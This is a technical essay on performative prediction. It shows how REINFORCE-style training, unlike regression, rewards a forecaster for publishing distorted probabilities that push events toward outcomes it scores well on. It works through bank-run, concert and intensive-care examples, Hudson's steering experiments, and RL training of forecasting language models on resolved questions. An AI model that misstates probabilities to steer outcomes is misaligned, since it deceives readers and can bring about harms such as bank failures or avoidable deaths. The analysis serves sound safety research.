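# How policy-gradient training rewards a forecast for changing its own outcome

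## Forecasts that change their outcomes, and the two parts of their gradient

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it describes. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that altered the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasts work. Everyday predictions can be performative too. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a navigation service reports that a road is quiet, it sends drivers onto that road, which makes it busier.

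Machine-learning systems now produce many of these forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. People also adjust to what such systems predict. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose five times whether to take one box or two, and after each round they saw what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose because participants changed their behaviour while its predictions stayed the same. Its accuracy stayed roughly level when it always predicted one box.

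Developers train forecasting models by gradient. They compute which small change to the model's parameters would raise its score, and step in that direction. Whether the direction accounts for the forecast's effect on the event depends on the training method. Regression on observed outcomes ignores this effect, but policy-gradient methods, which sample outputs from the model and make the well-rewarded ones more likely, can include it.

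### The score and the response function

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. This example comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). Let y = 1 if the run happens and y = 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a formula that scores the forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is −(p − y)², which ranges from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). A forecast of 70% scores −0.09 if the run happens and −0.49 if it does not. Higher scores are better here, whereas much of the machine-learning literature minimises a loss, which is a score with the sign reversed.

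The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that if an event has a fixed chance q, a forecast of exactly q has a higher expected score than any other forecast. A forecaster who wants a high score should therefore report what they believe. But this is guaranteed only if the choice of forecast doesn't change q. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules takes this condition for granted, and that John McCarthy stated it explicitly as an assumption in 1956.

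Dropping the assumption means replacing the fixed chance q with a response function f, where f(p) is the chance of the event when the newspaper publishes p. If the forecast has no effect, f is constant. If f slopes upwards, a higher forecast makes the event more likely, as when a prediction of high inflation sends people out to buy goods before prices rise. If f slopes downwards, a higher forecast makes the event less likely. In elections, the slope could be in either direction. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a strong public probability might make the front-runner's supporters complacent and alarm the other side into turning out. It gives Brexit and the 2016 US presidential election as suggestive cases, though observational evidence of this kind cannot establish that the forecasts caused the results.

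A deployed model issues many forecasts, and people may change more than the outcome in response. Loan applicants, for instance, rearrange their finances to suit a bank's credit model. The response function f therefore generalizes to a distribution map, introduced in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which assigns to each setting θ of the model's parameters the distribution D(θ) of data that results from deploying that model. The map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution. The function f is the narrower case in which only the outcome responds, and only to its own forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school district that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and sends help to those at risk. The help changes a pupil's chance of graduating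 but not their past record.

### Accuracy and influence

With chance f(p) the run happens and the forecast earns −(1 − p)². With chance 1 − f(p) it does not, and the forecast earns −p². Adding the two, each weighted by its chance, gives the expected Brier score:

J(p) = −f(p)(1 − 2p) − p²

The forecast p enters this expression both directly and through f, so the derivative has two parts:

J'(p) = 2(f(p) − p) + f'(p)(2p − 1)

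We call 2(f(p) − p) the accuracy term. It is the derivative of the score with respect to the forecast when the chance of the event is held fixed at its current value. It is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so it rewards moving the forecast towards that chance.

The influence term is f'(p)(2p − 1). The factor f'(p) measures how fast the chance of the event changes as the forecast changes. The factor 2p − 1 is the forecast's score if the event happens, −(1 − p)², minus its score if the event does not happen, −p². Their product rewards changes to the forecast that make the outcome it already favours more likely. At a forecast of 90%, the expected score rises if the run becomes more likely, and at 10% it rises if the run becomes less likely. At 50%, the score is the same whether or not the run happens, so the term is zero.

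The same split appears beyond this example. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, obtains the same two groups of terms for any smooth scoring rule, plus a penalty for failing an audit, which is zero here. For a model with parameters θ, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, divide the gradient into a part that holds the data distribution D(θ) fixed and a part for the shift in D(θ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar division for finite changes from one model to another, and call the two ways of doing well "learning" and "steering".

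### Fixed points and performative optima

A fixed point is a forecast p that equals the chance it brings about, so f(p) = p. Such a forecast remains accurate after people react to it. If f is continuous, it always has at least one fixed point, an argument that goes back to 1954 papers by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. The graph of a continuous f runs unbroken from the left edge of the unit square to the right, so it must touch the diagonal, where f(p) = p. If f jumps, its graph can miss the diagonal. Boeken and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the forecast is the probability of many Covid cases. The authorities impose distancing whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, and many cases follow if and only if they do not impose it. Any forecast up to 50% then makes many cases certain and any higher forecast makes them impossible, so no forecast is correct.

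A performative optimum is a forecast p that maximises J(p), the expected score when the forecast's own effect on the outcome is counted. Perdomo and colleagues also define performative stability. A forecast is stable if it has the best expected score when the chance it brings about is held fixed. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast for a fixed chance f(p) is f(p) itself, so the stable forecasts are the fixed points, where f(p) = p.

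The optimum is usually not a fixed point. In the formula for J'(p), the accuracy term is zero at a fixed point, which leaves f'(p)(2p − 1). Some nearby forecast therefore scores better, unless the response is flat at the fixed point or the fixed point is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for every twice-differentiable strictly proper score. If one draws the response function at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability one no forecast strictly between the extremes is both a fixed point and optimal.

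Their bank run makes a good test case. They take f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting those into the formulas, together with a forecast of 100%, gives:

| Forecast p | Chance f(p) | Accuracy term | Influence term | Expected score J(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.320 | −0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | +0.245 | −0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | +0.512 | −0.090 |
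| 1.00 | 0.946 | −0.108 | +0.265 | −0.054 |

The last row shows the performative optimum. The newspaper gets its best score by forecasting a bank run with 100% certainty, and the run then has a 94.6% chance of happening. A forecaster that starts at 10% and climbs J in small steps never reaches this optimum. It settles near 3% instead, which understates the true chance of about 8%. The fixed points at 10% and 90% have the same score, although the bank's depositors would prefer the one at 10%. The score measures only how predictable the outcome is and how well the forecast matches it, so a near-certain bank run can score well.

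When the optimum lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms must cancel, which puts the gap between truth and forecast at

f(p) − p = f'(p)(½ − p)

So the gap is large when the response is steep and the forecast far from 50%. For a straight-line response with slope a and fixed point c, setting J'(p) to zero gives the closed form that Chan derives:

p = c + a(2c − 1)/(2 − 4a)

This holds for slopes below one half, as long as the result is between 0 and 1. The optimum is further from 50% than the fixed point when the slope is positive, and closer when it is negative. Perdomo and colleagues find the same pattern for a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. If the forecast is ½ ± θ, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the effect, so the two agree only when ε is zero. Above a slope of one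 half, J curves upwards, so the best forecast is always 0 or 1.

A better scoring rule can partly close the gap for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the optimum as close to the truth as one likes, given a limit on how steep f can be, but the stakes under these rules vary enormously across the range of probabilities. They also show that no proper rule can achieve this with three or more outcomes.

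The literature disagrees about whether to aim for the optimum or a stable point. Izzo and colleagues regard the optimum as the real objective of training and a stable point as a substitute that can be far from it. That is reasonable if the score measures what the developer cares about, such as a bank's losses. Oesterheld and colleagues are concerned with probabilities reported to readers, where a forecast that misstates the event's probability to score better is a kind of dishonesty. For public forecasts the second view is more convincing, since a probability is of little use if nobody can take it at face value.

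### A gradient from samples alone

To compute the influence term directly, a developer would need f'(p), which recorded outcomes do not provide. The record shows whether the bank failed, but not what would have happened under a different forecast. However, a standard method can estimate the gradient of an expected reward without differentiating the reward.

Let a model with parameters θ produce output x with probability π(x), which depends on θ, and let R(x) be the average reward that follows output x. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. Then

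∇E[R(x)] = ∇ Σ π(x)R(x) = Σ R(x)∇π(x)

= Σ π(x)R(x)∇log π(x), because ∇log π(x) = ∇π(x)/π(x)

= E[R(x)∇log π(x)]

This is the log-derivative identity. The left-hand side is the quantity a developer wants. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so one can estimate it by sampling an output, observing the reward, and multiplying the reward by the gradient of that output's log-probability. A step along the estimate makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The estimate requires only the value of R at the sampled output, not its slope or its causes. For a given x, R(x) must not change with θ, or differentiating it adds another term.

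*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists several names for the method, including the likelihood ratio method, REINFORCE and the score-function estimator. The last name can confuse readers who come from forecasting, because statisticians call ∇log π(x) the "score function", which is unrelated to the score that a scoring rule assigns. From here on, "score" has the forecasting sense except in the name "score-function estimator".

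Estimates from single samples are noisy. With the Brier score, one reason is that the reward is never positive, so a step based on one sampled forecast makes that forecast less likely even if it was the best one available. It takes many samples for bad forecasts to lose more probability than good ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a number b, called a baseline, from the reward and use (R(x) − b)∇log π(x) as the estimate. If b is close to the average reward, forecasts that did better than average become more likely and the rest become less likely.

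The baseline does not alter the average gradient. Probabilities sum to one whatever θ is, so

E[∇log π(x)] = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇1 = 0

and b times zero is zero. But b has to be independent of the sampled output. In the extreme case, setting b equal to R(x) itself would wipe out the gradient altogether.

The identity holds for any reward, but it does not show whether the influence term is present. That depends on whether the sampled forecast could have affected the outcome used to compute its reward R. For each way of training a forecaster, we therefore ask whether the update contains the influence term and, if so, how the term enters.

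## One probability forecast trained by regression and by REINFORCE

The simplest forecaster has one adjustable number, the forecast itself. It publishes a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and the training method adjusts the next forecast based on the result. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse this setup in an appendix on online learning, or training on outcomes as they arrive. The response function sets the probability of each outcome based on the forecast just published, so every forecast can affect its own label.

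For a numerical example, suppose a website announces each week the probability that a concert will sell out, and some readers buy sooner when the number is high. Let the response function be

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6)

Raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance of a sell-out by 3 points, and 60% is the only fixed point. To keep the example to a single number, we assume that every week's concert has the same response function and that readers forget last week's forecast.

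### The regression update

Under regression, the website publishes p, records the outcome y, and differentiates the Brier score −(p − y)² with y held at its recorded value. The derivative is 2(y − p), so the update is

p ← p + 2α(y − p)

where α is a small step size. A sell-out pulls the forecast up and unsold seats pull it down. At a forecast of 60%, the derivative is +0.8 after a sell-out, which has a 60% chance, and −1.2 otherwise. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, so the forecast has no tendency to move.

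At any forecast p, the outcome y averages f(p), so the derivative averages 2(f(p) − p), which is the accuracy term alone. The forecast did shift the odds of its label, but the derivative treats the label as a constant, so the update omits the shift. Regression differentiates the score of each outcome and then averages over outcomes. Averaging first gives J(p), whose derivative also contains f'(p).

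*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, expresses this with a stop-gradient, which tells software to use a quantity's value but treat it as constant when differentiating. The average regression update is the gradient of the expected score with a stop-gradient on f(p). Regression needs no explicit stop-gradient in the code because a recorded 0 or 1 has no derivative.

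The Brier score is not special here. For any proper scoring rule, let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast p, that is, when the chance of the event is also p. If G is smooth enough, Oesterheld and colleagues show that

J'(p) = G''(p)(f(p) − p) + f'(p)G'(p)

and that regression follows only the part with G''(p). For the Brier score G(p) = −p(1 − p), so G''(p) = 2 and G'(p) = 2p − 1, which gives back the two terms from before. As long as G'' is positive, regression can come to rest only at a fixed point.

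Whether the forecast reaches a fixed point depends on the slope of f. In the concert example, an average step multiplies the distance from 60% by 1 − 1.4α, so the forecast moves toward 60% from either side. If f has a slope greater than 1 at a fixed point, the forecast moves away from that point instead, because readers overreact to each correction. Training on single outcomes also adds noise, so the developer has to shrink α over time for the forecast to settle. Training on batches of outcomes reduces that noise without changing the fixed points. Training on the average of all past scores doesn't change them either. Treutlein and Hudson prove that forecasts trained this way converge to a fixed point if they converge at all.

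Oesterheld and colleagues then remark that policy gradients would instead optimize for the performative optimum. They say the same of a learned Q-function, which here estimates the average score that each possible forecast earns. The Q-function matters here because a developer can fit it by ordinary regression, with the score as the label. If the website tries forecasts at random and records their scores, the estimate for forecast p approaches J(p), which includes the effect of the forecast on the outcome. Picking the forecast with the highest estimate then gives the performative optimum. They don't explain why the claim holds for policy gradients, but the proof is short.

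### Sampling the forecast

Let the website now draw its forecast at random. Each week the model samples a number x from a normal distribution with centre m and standard deviation 0.05, publishes x, and receives the Brier score of x on that week's outcome. Training adjusts m. For this distribution ∇log π(x) equals (x − m)/0.0025, so with a baseline b the REINFORCE estimate is

(score − b)(x − m)/0.0025

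In this example, m starts at 0.6 and b is −0.24, the average score of a 60% forecast. Two typical draws are 0.55 and 0.65, one standard deviation either side of m. The table gives the average estimate for each draw, first with the real response and then with the chance of a sell-out held at 60%.

| Published x | Chance of a sell-out | Average score | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.585 | −0.2440 | +0.08 |
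| 0.65 | 0.615 | −0.2380 | +0.04 |
| 0.55 | held at 0.600 | −0.2425 | +0.05 |
| 0.65 | held at 0.600 | −0.2425 | −0.05 |

If the chance is held at 60%, the two draws score equally badly and their gradient estimates for m cancel, as in regression. If the chance responds to the forecast, the high draw scores better than the low one. The two estimates then average +0.06, and because J is quadratic in this example, the average over the whole normal distribution is also exactly +0.06. REINFORCE therefore moves the forecast upwards at the fixed point, where the regression gradient is 0.

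A forecast of 60% scores −0.16 if the concert sells out and −0.36 if it does not, so the forecaster scores 0.2 higher with a sell-out. Each point added to the forecast raises the chance of a sell-out by 0.3 points, and 0.3 × 0.2 gives the figure of 0.06. Treutlein and Hudson's earlier post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compares this with a trader who already owns securities that pay out if an event occurs. The trader will buy a few more at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the securities they already own.

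The general proof applies the log-derivative identity to the forecast and the outcome together. A given pair (x, y) has probability π(x)P(y | x), where P(1 | x) = f(x) and P(0 | x) = 1 − f(x). Writing S(x, y) for the score, the identity gives

∇E[S(x, y)] = E[S(x, y)(∇log π(x) + ∇log P(y | x))]

The model's parameters determine which x it is likely to sample. Once the website has published x, readers respond to x, and the parameters have no further effect on whether the concert sells out. P(y | x) therefore does not contain the parameters, and its gradient is zero:

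∇E[S(x, y)] = E[S(x, y)∇log π(x)]

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE update. It requires no model of f, yet it is the gradient of the full expected score, because the average score at a given x is J(x), which already includes the effect of publishing x. If training only shifts the centre of the distribution, the gradient is the average of J'(x) over the sampled forecasts, which includes both the accuracy term and the influence term.

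The same cancellation occurs in reinforcement learning with many steps. *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)* (Ma, Stanford lecture notes) writes the log-probability of a whole run as a sum of terms for the agent's choices and terms for the environment's transitions. The transition terms have zero gradient, so the agent can learn without knowing how its environment works. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule for any arrangement of random and deterministic steps. If a sampled quantity lies on every path from the parameters to a later outcome, the outcome's probability need not be differentiable, or even known. In the concert example, the published forecast x is the sampled quantity.

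Sampling adds the influence term only when readers see the sampled forecast. If the website instead publishes m and uses the sampled numbers only for scoring, readers respond to m, and the outcome has the same distribution whichever x the model draws. The REINFORCE update then averages 2(f(m) − m), which is just the accuracy term. A method called decoupled approval uses this to run a policy gradient without the influence term.

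A developer can use REINFORCE without knowing f, but the gradient estimates are noisy. In the concert example, a draw of 0.65 gives an estimate of +2.35 after a sell-out and −3.65 otherwise, while a draw of 0.55 gives −0.75 after a sell-out and +1.25 otherwise. These estimates average 0.06 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the standard error falls to the size of the gradient only after about 1,300 weeks of forecasts. A narrower forecast distribution makes the estimates noisier, because the estimate divides by the variance, and the method fails if the distribution has no spread. Weak influence could therefore be present in the average update and still go unlearned in a short training run.

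### What a deterministic forecaster would need to know

If the forecaster always publishes the same p, no sampled quantity stands between the parameter and the outcome. The parameter now appears in the outcome's probability as well as in the score, and the gradient has two parts:

J'(p) = E[∂S(p, y)/∂p] + E[S(p, y) ∂log P(y | p)/∂p]

Regression computes the part of the gradient that contains the derivative of the score and omits the part that contains the derivative of the outcome's log-probability. The omitted part averages to f'(p)(2p − 1), the influence term. To estimate it from one outcome, the website would have to multiply the score by f'(p)/f(p) after a sell-out and by −f'(p)/(1 − f(p)) otherwise. At 60% these factors are 0.5 and −0.75, and the average is 0.6 × (−0.08) + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.06, the same number that REINFORCE found by trial. This calculation requires both the value and the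 slope of the response function, which is why Izzo and colleagues try to estimate how the data respond.

When the response to a forecast is a computer program, a developer can differentiate through it. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, did this in a toy environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A model predicted the outcome of each action, a simulated decision-maker favoured the actions with the best predicted results, and Hudson backpropagated the log score's gradient through that choice. The model became most accurate about the actions its predictions led the decision-maker to take. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility levelled off early.

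In a second experiment, Hudson started from a model that had already learned to steer and removed the part of the gradient that passes through the decision-maker's choice. Steering declined, and the decision-maker's utility rose. Scoring two slightly different predictions against each other in a zero-sum contest undid the steering faster. The experiments confirm that the same model and scoring rule produce different behaviour depending on whether the gradient includes the prediction's influence on the choice. They do not test REINFORCE, because Hudson could differentiate the decision-maker's response.

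Knowing the slope would not always be enough. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The response function is flat on both sides of the threshold, so f'(p) = 0 almost everywhere, and a forecaster that followed the exact derivative would get no influence term. REINFORCE avoids this problem. Schulman and colleagues point out that the score-function estimator works even when the reward jumps, provided the sampling probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.

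More patients would die under REINFORCE than under regression. A forecast of exactly 70% brings no extra care and has an average Brier score of −0.13. Just above 70%, the forecast triggers the care and the average score falls to about −0.41, because most of the patients then survive. REINFORCE therefore settles at or just below 70%, where 90% of them die. Regression pushes the forecast up towards 90% whenever it is below the threshold and down towards 20% whenever it is above, so the forecast has no fixed point and hovers around 70%. The average update must then be close to zero, so deaths also average about 70%. Both death rates are far above the 20% that the hospital could achieve by giving everyone the extra care.

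### Where the two methods settle

In the concert example, J'(p) = 0.54 − 0.8p, which is zero at p = 0.675. REINFORCE raises the centre of its distribution from 60% to 67.5%, where the accuracy term of −0.105 and the influence term of +0.105 cancel. If training can also adjust the spread, it narrows the distribution around that point. The true chance of a sell-out is then 62.25%, so the website overstates it by about five percentage points. The expected score rises only from −0.24 to −0.23775. The score is nearly flat close to an optimum, so training can make the forecast noticeably inaccurate for a small gain in score.

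The optimum moves quickly as the response steepens. In the table, only the slope changes from row to row. The fixed point, where regression settles, is always 60%.

| Slope of f | Optimal forecast | Chance of a sell-out | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.60125 | −0.23988 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.6225 | −0.23775 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | −0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | −0.200 |

The optimal forecast reaches 100% at a slope of 4/9, a little before the last row. At a slope of 0.5, J is a straight line that rises by 0.1 as the forecast goes from 0% to 100%, so a higher forecast always earns more reward on average. REINFORCE therefore ends at a forecast of 100%, and at that forecast a sell-out happens 80% of the time.

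With several fixed points, the starting forecast matters too. In the bank run of Oesterheld and colleagues, the slope of f is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point and 0.64 at the 90% one, so both attract regression. At 60% it is 1.225, and regression moves away in whichever direction it starts. The derivative of the expected score is

J'(p) = −12p³ + 18.9p² − 6.94p + 0.197

which crosses zero at about 0.031, a peak, and at about 0.516, a trough. From 30%, regression and REINFORCE both move downwards, but at different speeds: the accuracy term there is −0.108 and the influence term −0.4. For a REINFORCE forecaster with a very narrow distribution, the end points are as follows.

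| Start | Regression ends at | Chance of a run | REINFORCE ends at | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.946 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.946 |

The middle row shows the largest effect of the influence term. At 55% the forecast is slightly too high, and regression lowers it until depositors calm down. REINFORCE adds a stronger upward push, because a forecast above 50% scores better when a run is more likely. Two newspapers could therefore start with the same forecast and the same readers, and the training method would determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

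A wider distribution can also keep REINFORCE from settling at the lower peak. Suppose the model assigns a separate probability to each whole percentage and trains those probabilities directly. On average, REINFORCE then favours every forecast that scores above the model's current average. A forecast of 100% has the highest expected score, −0.054, so it is always favoured. A model that starts with some probability on every forecast can therefore reach 100% even if most of its early forecasts are low, although in a short run of noisy samples it may concentrate on forecasts near 3% first.

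The forecast of complete certainty results from using the Brier score, which limits the penalty for being wrong to 1. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, has no such limit. Under it, the best forecast in the bank-run example is about 97%, which is more believable than complete certainty, but the bank is hardly better off because the chance of a run is still about 94%.

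### How far the optimum can stray from the truth

Under a general proper scoring rule, the gap between the forecast p and the true probability f(p) at an interior optimum is f'(p)G'(p)/G''(p). Here f'(p) is how strongly the forecast influences the event, G'(p) is how much the score rewards a more extreme chance, and G''(p) is how sharply it penalizes inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this to an upper bound on the gap for any number of outcomes. They also show that if f is nowhere steeper than some L < 1, the distance from the optimum to the fixed point is at most that bound divided by 1 − L.

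For one yes-or-no event and a straight-line response with slope α, the Brier score allows a gap of at most α/2. The simulations in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* reach this limit for slopes up to one half. At steeper slopes the largest gap shrinks, because the optimal forecast cannot exceed 100% and the response function comes closer to making any forecast true. The paper puts the largest gap under the logarithmic score at roughly α/5 for slopes up to one half, so at a slope of one quarter the gap can reach about 5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 under the Brier score.

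Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They drew 1,000 random linear response functions, computed the optimal forecast for each, and dropped 52 cases that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average Euclidean distance between the optimal forecast and the true distribution was 0.100. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces about the same distance. Half the cases lay between 0.042 and 0.138. The optimal forecast was farther from the fixed point, at an average distance of 0.152.

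Inaccuracy had a correlation of only about 0.31 with the strength of the influence, compared with 0.41 with the fixed point's distance from an even split among the outcomes. The forecaster has more to gain from influencing the outcome when the fixed point is further from an even split. The general bound exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average, so a developer who knew only the steepness of f could predict little about the error.

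These numbers describe the optimum for a policy gradient. Nobody trained a forecaster to produce them, and a real one might not reach the optimum with too few samples. The random response functions also let the forecast change the outcome a good deal. When few people read a forecast, f is nearly flat and the optimum is almost equal to the true probability.

### Whether fixed points are better forecasts

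The main argument for fixed points is that readers can use the forecast as the actual probability. Someone who sees 60% on the regression-trained website can plan for a 60% chance. The REINFORCE-trained site shows 67.5% when the true chance is 62.25%, and a reader would need to know the response function and the scoring rule to work that out.

Oesterheld and colleagues also value that regression does not select among fixed points by their scores. In the bank run, training that starts from a forecast below 60% ends at 10%, and training that starts above 60% ends at 90%, regardless of which outcome would be easier to predict. A developer might therefore use a regression-trained forecaster only for questions with a single, acceptable fixed point. The same restriction would not make a REINFORCE forecaster accurate, because its optimum differs from the fixed point even when there is only one.

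An older post, *Predictors as Agents*, argued instead that predictive training would lead a powerful enough predictor to choose, among self-fulfilling predictions, the one on which it scored best. Its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model makes prediction A 70% of the time and prediction B 30% of the time, and each comes true because the model made it. The training data then contain A and B in the same proportions, so a model that learns to match the data keeps making them at the same rates, even if B is easier to predict. The author still expected some drift and a tilt towards simpler predictions. REINFORCE would instead shift the proportions towards whichever prediction earned the higher score.

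This protection covers the gradient update but can fail elsewhere in the process. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a developer who tries different training settings and keeps the ones with the highest total score on live forecasts. Those scores are compared after the forecasts have had their effect, so the search favours forecasters that influence outcomes, even if each learned by regression. Hudson adds that a model might learn from historical data to search for high-scoring forecasts, and continue to do so once its forecasts can change events. The missing influence term is therefore good evidence about what training rewards, but weaker evidence about what a trained system will do in a new setting.

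An accurate forecast can also lead to a bad outcome. The bank-run forecaster that starts at 70% settles at an accurate 90%, and the bank will probably fail because of that forecast. When the forecaster starts at 30%, the accurate forecast of 10% comes with more bank runs than REINFORCE's inaccurate 3%, which lowers the chance to 8.2%. Treutlein and Hudson accept that fixed points can be harmful and that a capable system might steer events just to reach one. They consider forecasters safest when they predict only what they cannot influence. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always efficiently achievable, however predictions affect the data, but shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. In the intensive-care example, the regression forecaster is right on average in predicting a 70% death rate,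 but the hospital could have cut that rate to 20%.

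## Language models trained by reinforcement on questions that have already resolved

REINFORCE's average update includes the influence term when a sampled forecast can change the outcome it is scored against. Several teams now train forecasting language models with policy gradients, but they use questions whose answers are already known. Most of these questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and each question ends with a recorded answer. Forecasts sampled during training can't change those answers, so the average update contains no influence term.

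### From a question to an update

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and wrote a prompt containing the question and news headlines from before that date. The model produced a rollout, which is written reasoning that ends in a probability. A program extracted the probability, looked up the recorded outcome and assigned the negative Brier score as the reward. A rollout with no readable probability earned −1, the worst possible score. The update made every token (word fragment) of a well-rewarded rollout more likely, including those in the reasoning.

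They tried several algorithms for the update. One was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question, four in this case, and compares each reward with the group's average. Rollout i, with reward R_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

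Training then raises or lowers the log-probability of the rollout's tokens in proportion to A_i. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalizes departures from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose four rollouts forecast a 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% chance that a concert will sell out, and it does. All four are scored against that recorded outcome, so their rewards are −0.25, −0.2025, −0.1225 and −0.09, with an average of about −0.166. Training then makes the two higher forecasts more likely, because their rewards are above average, and the two lower ones less likely. If the concert had not sold out, all four would be scored against that outcome instead, and training would make the two lower forecasts more likely and the two higher ones less likely.

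A baseline should not depend on the sampled output. The group average does, because it includes the rollout's own reward, but this does little harm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that without division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. With four rollouts, the average update is a quarter smaller but has the same direction.

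Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 later questions. The table includes a version of GRPO without the division, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group average. They added 100,000 automatically generated questions to the training data for both. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so lower is better.

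| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | −0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | −0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | −0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | −0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | −0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model outperformed o1, a much larger model that was among the strongest when it came out in 2024, but still did much worse than the market. The training was "strictly online", meaning that the model trained on each question once, in chronological order. But all the questions had resolved before training began, so no rollout could change the outcome used to score it.

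### Why the influence term is zero

When the model samples a forecast x, the outcome y is already in the dataset. The response function for that question is therefore f(p) = y for every p. Its slope f'(p) is zero, so the influence term f'(p)(2p − 1) is also zero.

A model usually cannot tell from the prompt how a question resolved, so it learns from many questions that look alike. If a share q of them resolved "yes", then f(p) = q, which still does not depend on the forecast p, and J'(x) = 2(q − x). For forecasts drawn around a centre m, as on the concert website, REINFORCE averages J'(x) over the draws and gets 2(q − m), which is exactly the regression gradient. With records in which 60% of concerts sold out, REINFORCE and regression both settle at 60%, whereas live REINFORCE went to 67.5%.

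The equivalence doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Because y is the same whichever forecast the model samples, one record is enough to score every forecast it could have made. If the model only had to choose among 99 percentages, a developer could compute all 99 scores and differentiate the expected score

Σ π(x)S(x, y)

directly, with y as a constant label. REINFORCE estimates the same gradient from samples. On a live question this shortcut would fail.

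Developers still have a reason to use a policy gradient, because the forecast comes at the end of a long chain of sampled words and ordinary differentiation cannot pass through the sampling. REINFORCE can credit the reasoning that led to a good forecast even when the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

Old records can reflect the influence of other forecasts. Suppose the concert website had announced 80% every week, which gives a 66% chance of a sell-out under the example's response function. A model trained on those records would learn to forecast 66%, whether by regression or by REINFORCE. Once the website published 66%, the chance would fall to 61.8%, so a forecast that matched the old records would be about four points too high in use. Each retraining on fresh records would bring the forecast closer to the fixed point at 60%, because the new records would reflect the previous model's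 forecast.

### The Brier gradient from a sampled answer

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give an identity that shows where the argument uses a fixed outcome. They credit the observation to the developer of an open model called eve-rlcd. A model gives each possible answer a a probability p_a. Let c_a be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The model samples one answer and receives the reward c_a − p_a, which the update treats as a plain number. On average, the REINFORCE update is

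E[(c_a − p_a)∇log p_a] = Σ p_a(c_a − p_a)∇log p_a

= Σ (c_a − p_a)∇p_a

= ½∇[−Σ (p_a − c_a)²]

The last line is half the gradient of the Brier score, summed over all the answers. Sampling and rewarding one answer at a time therefore trains all the probabilities as regression would.

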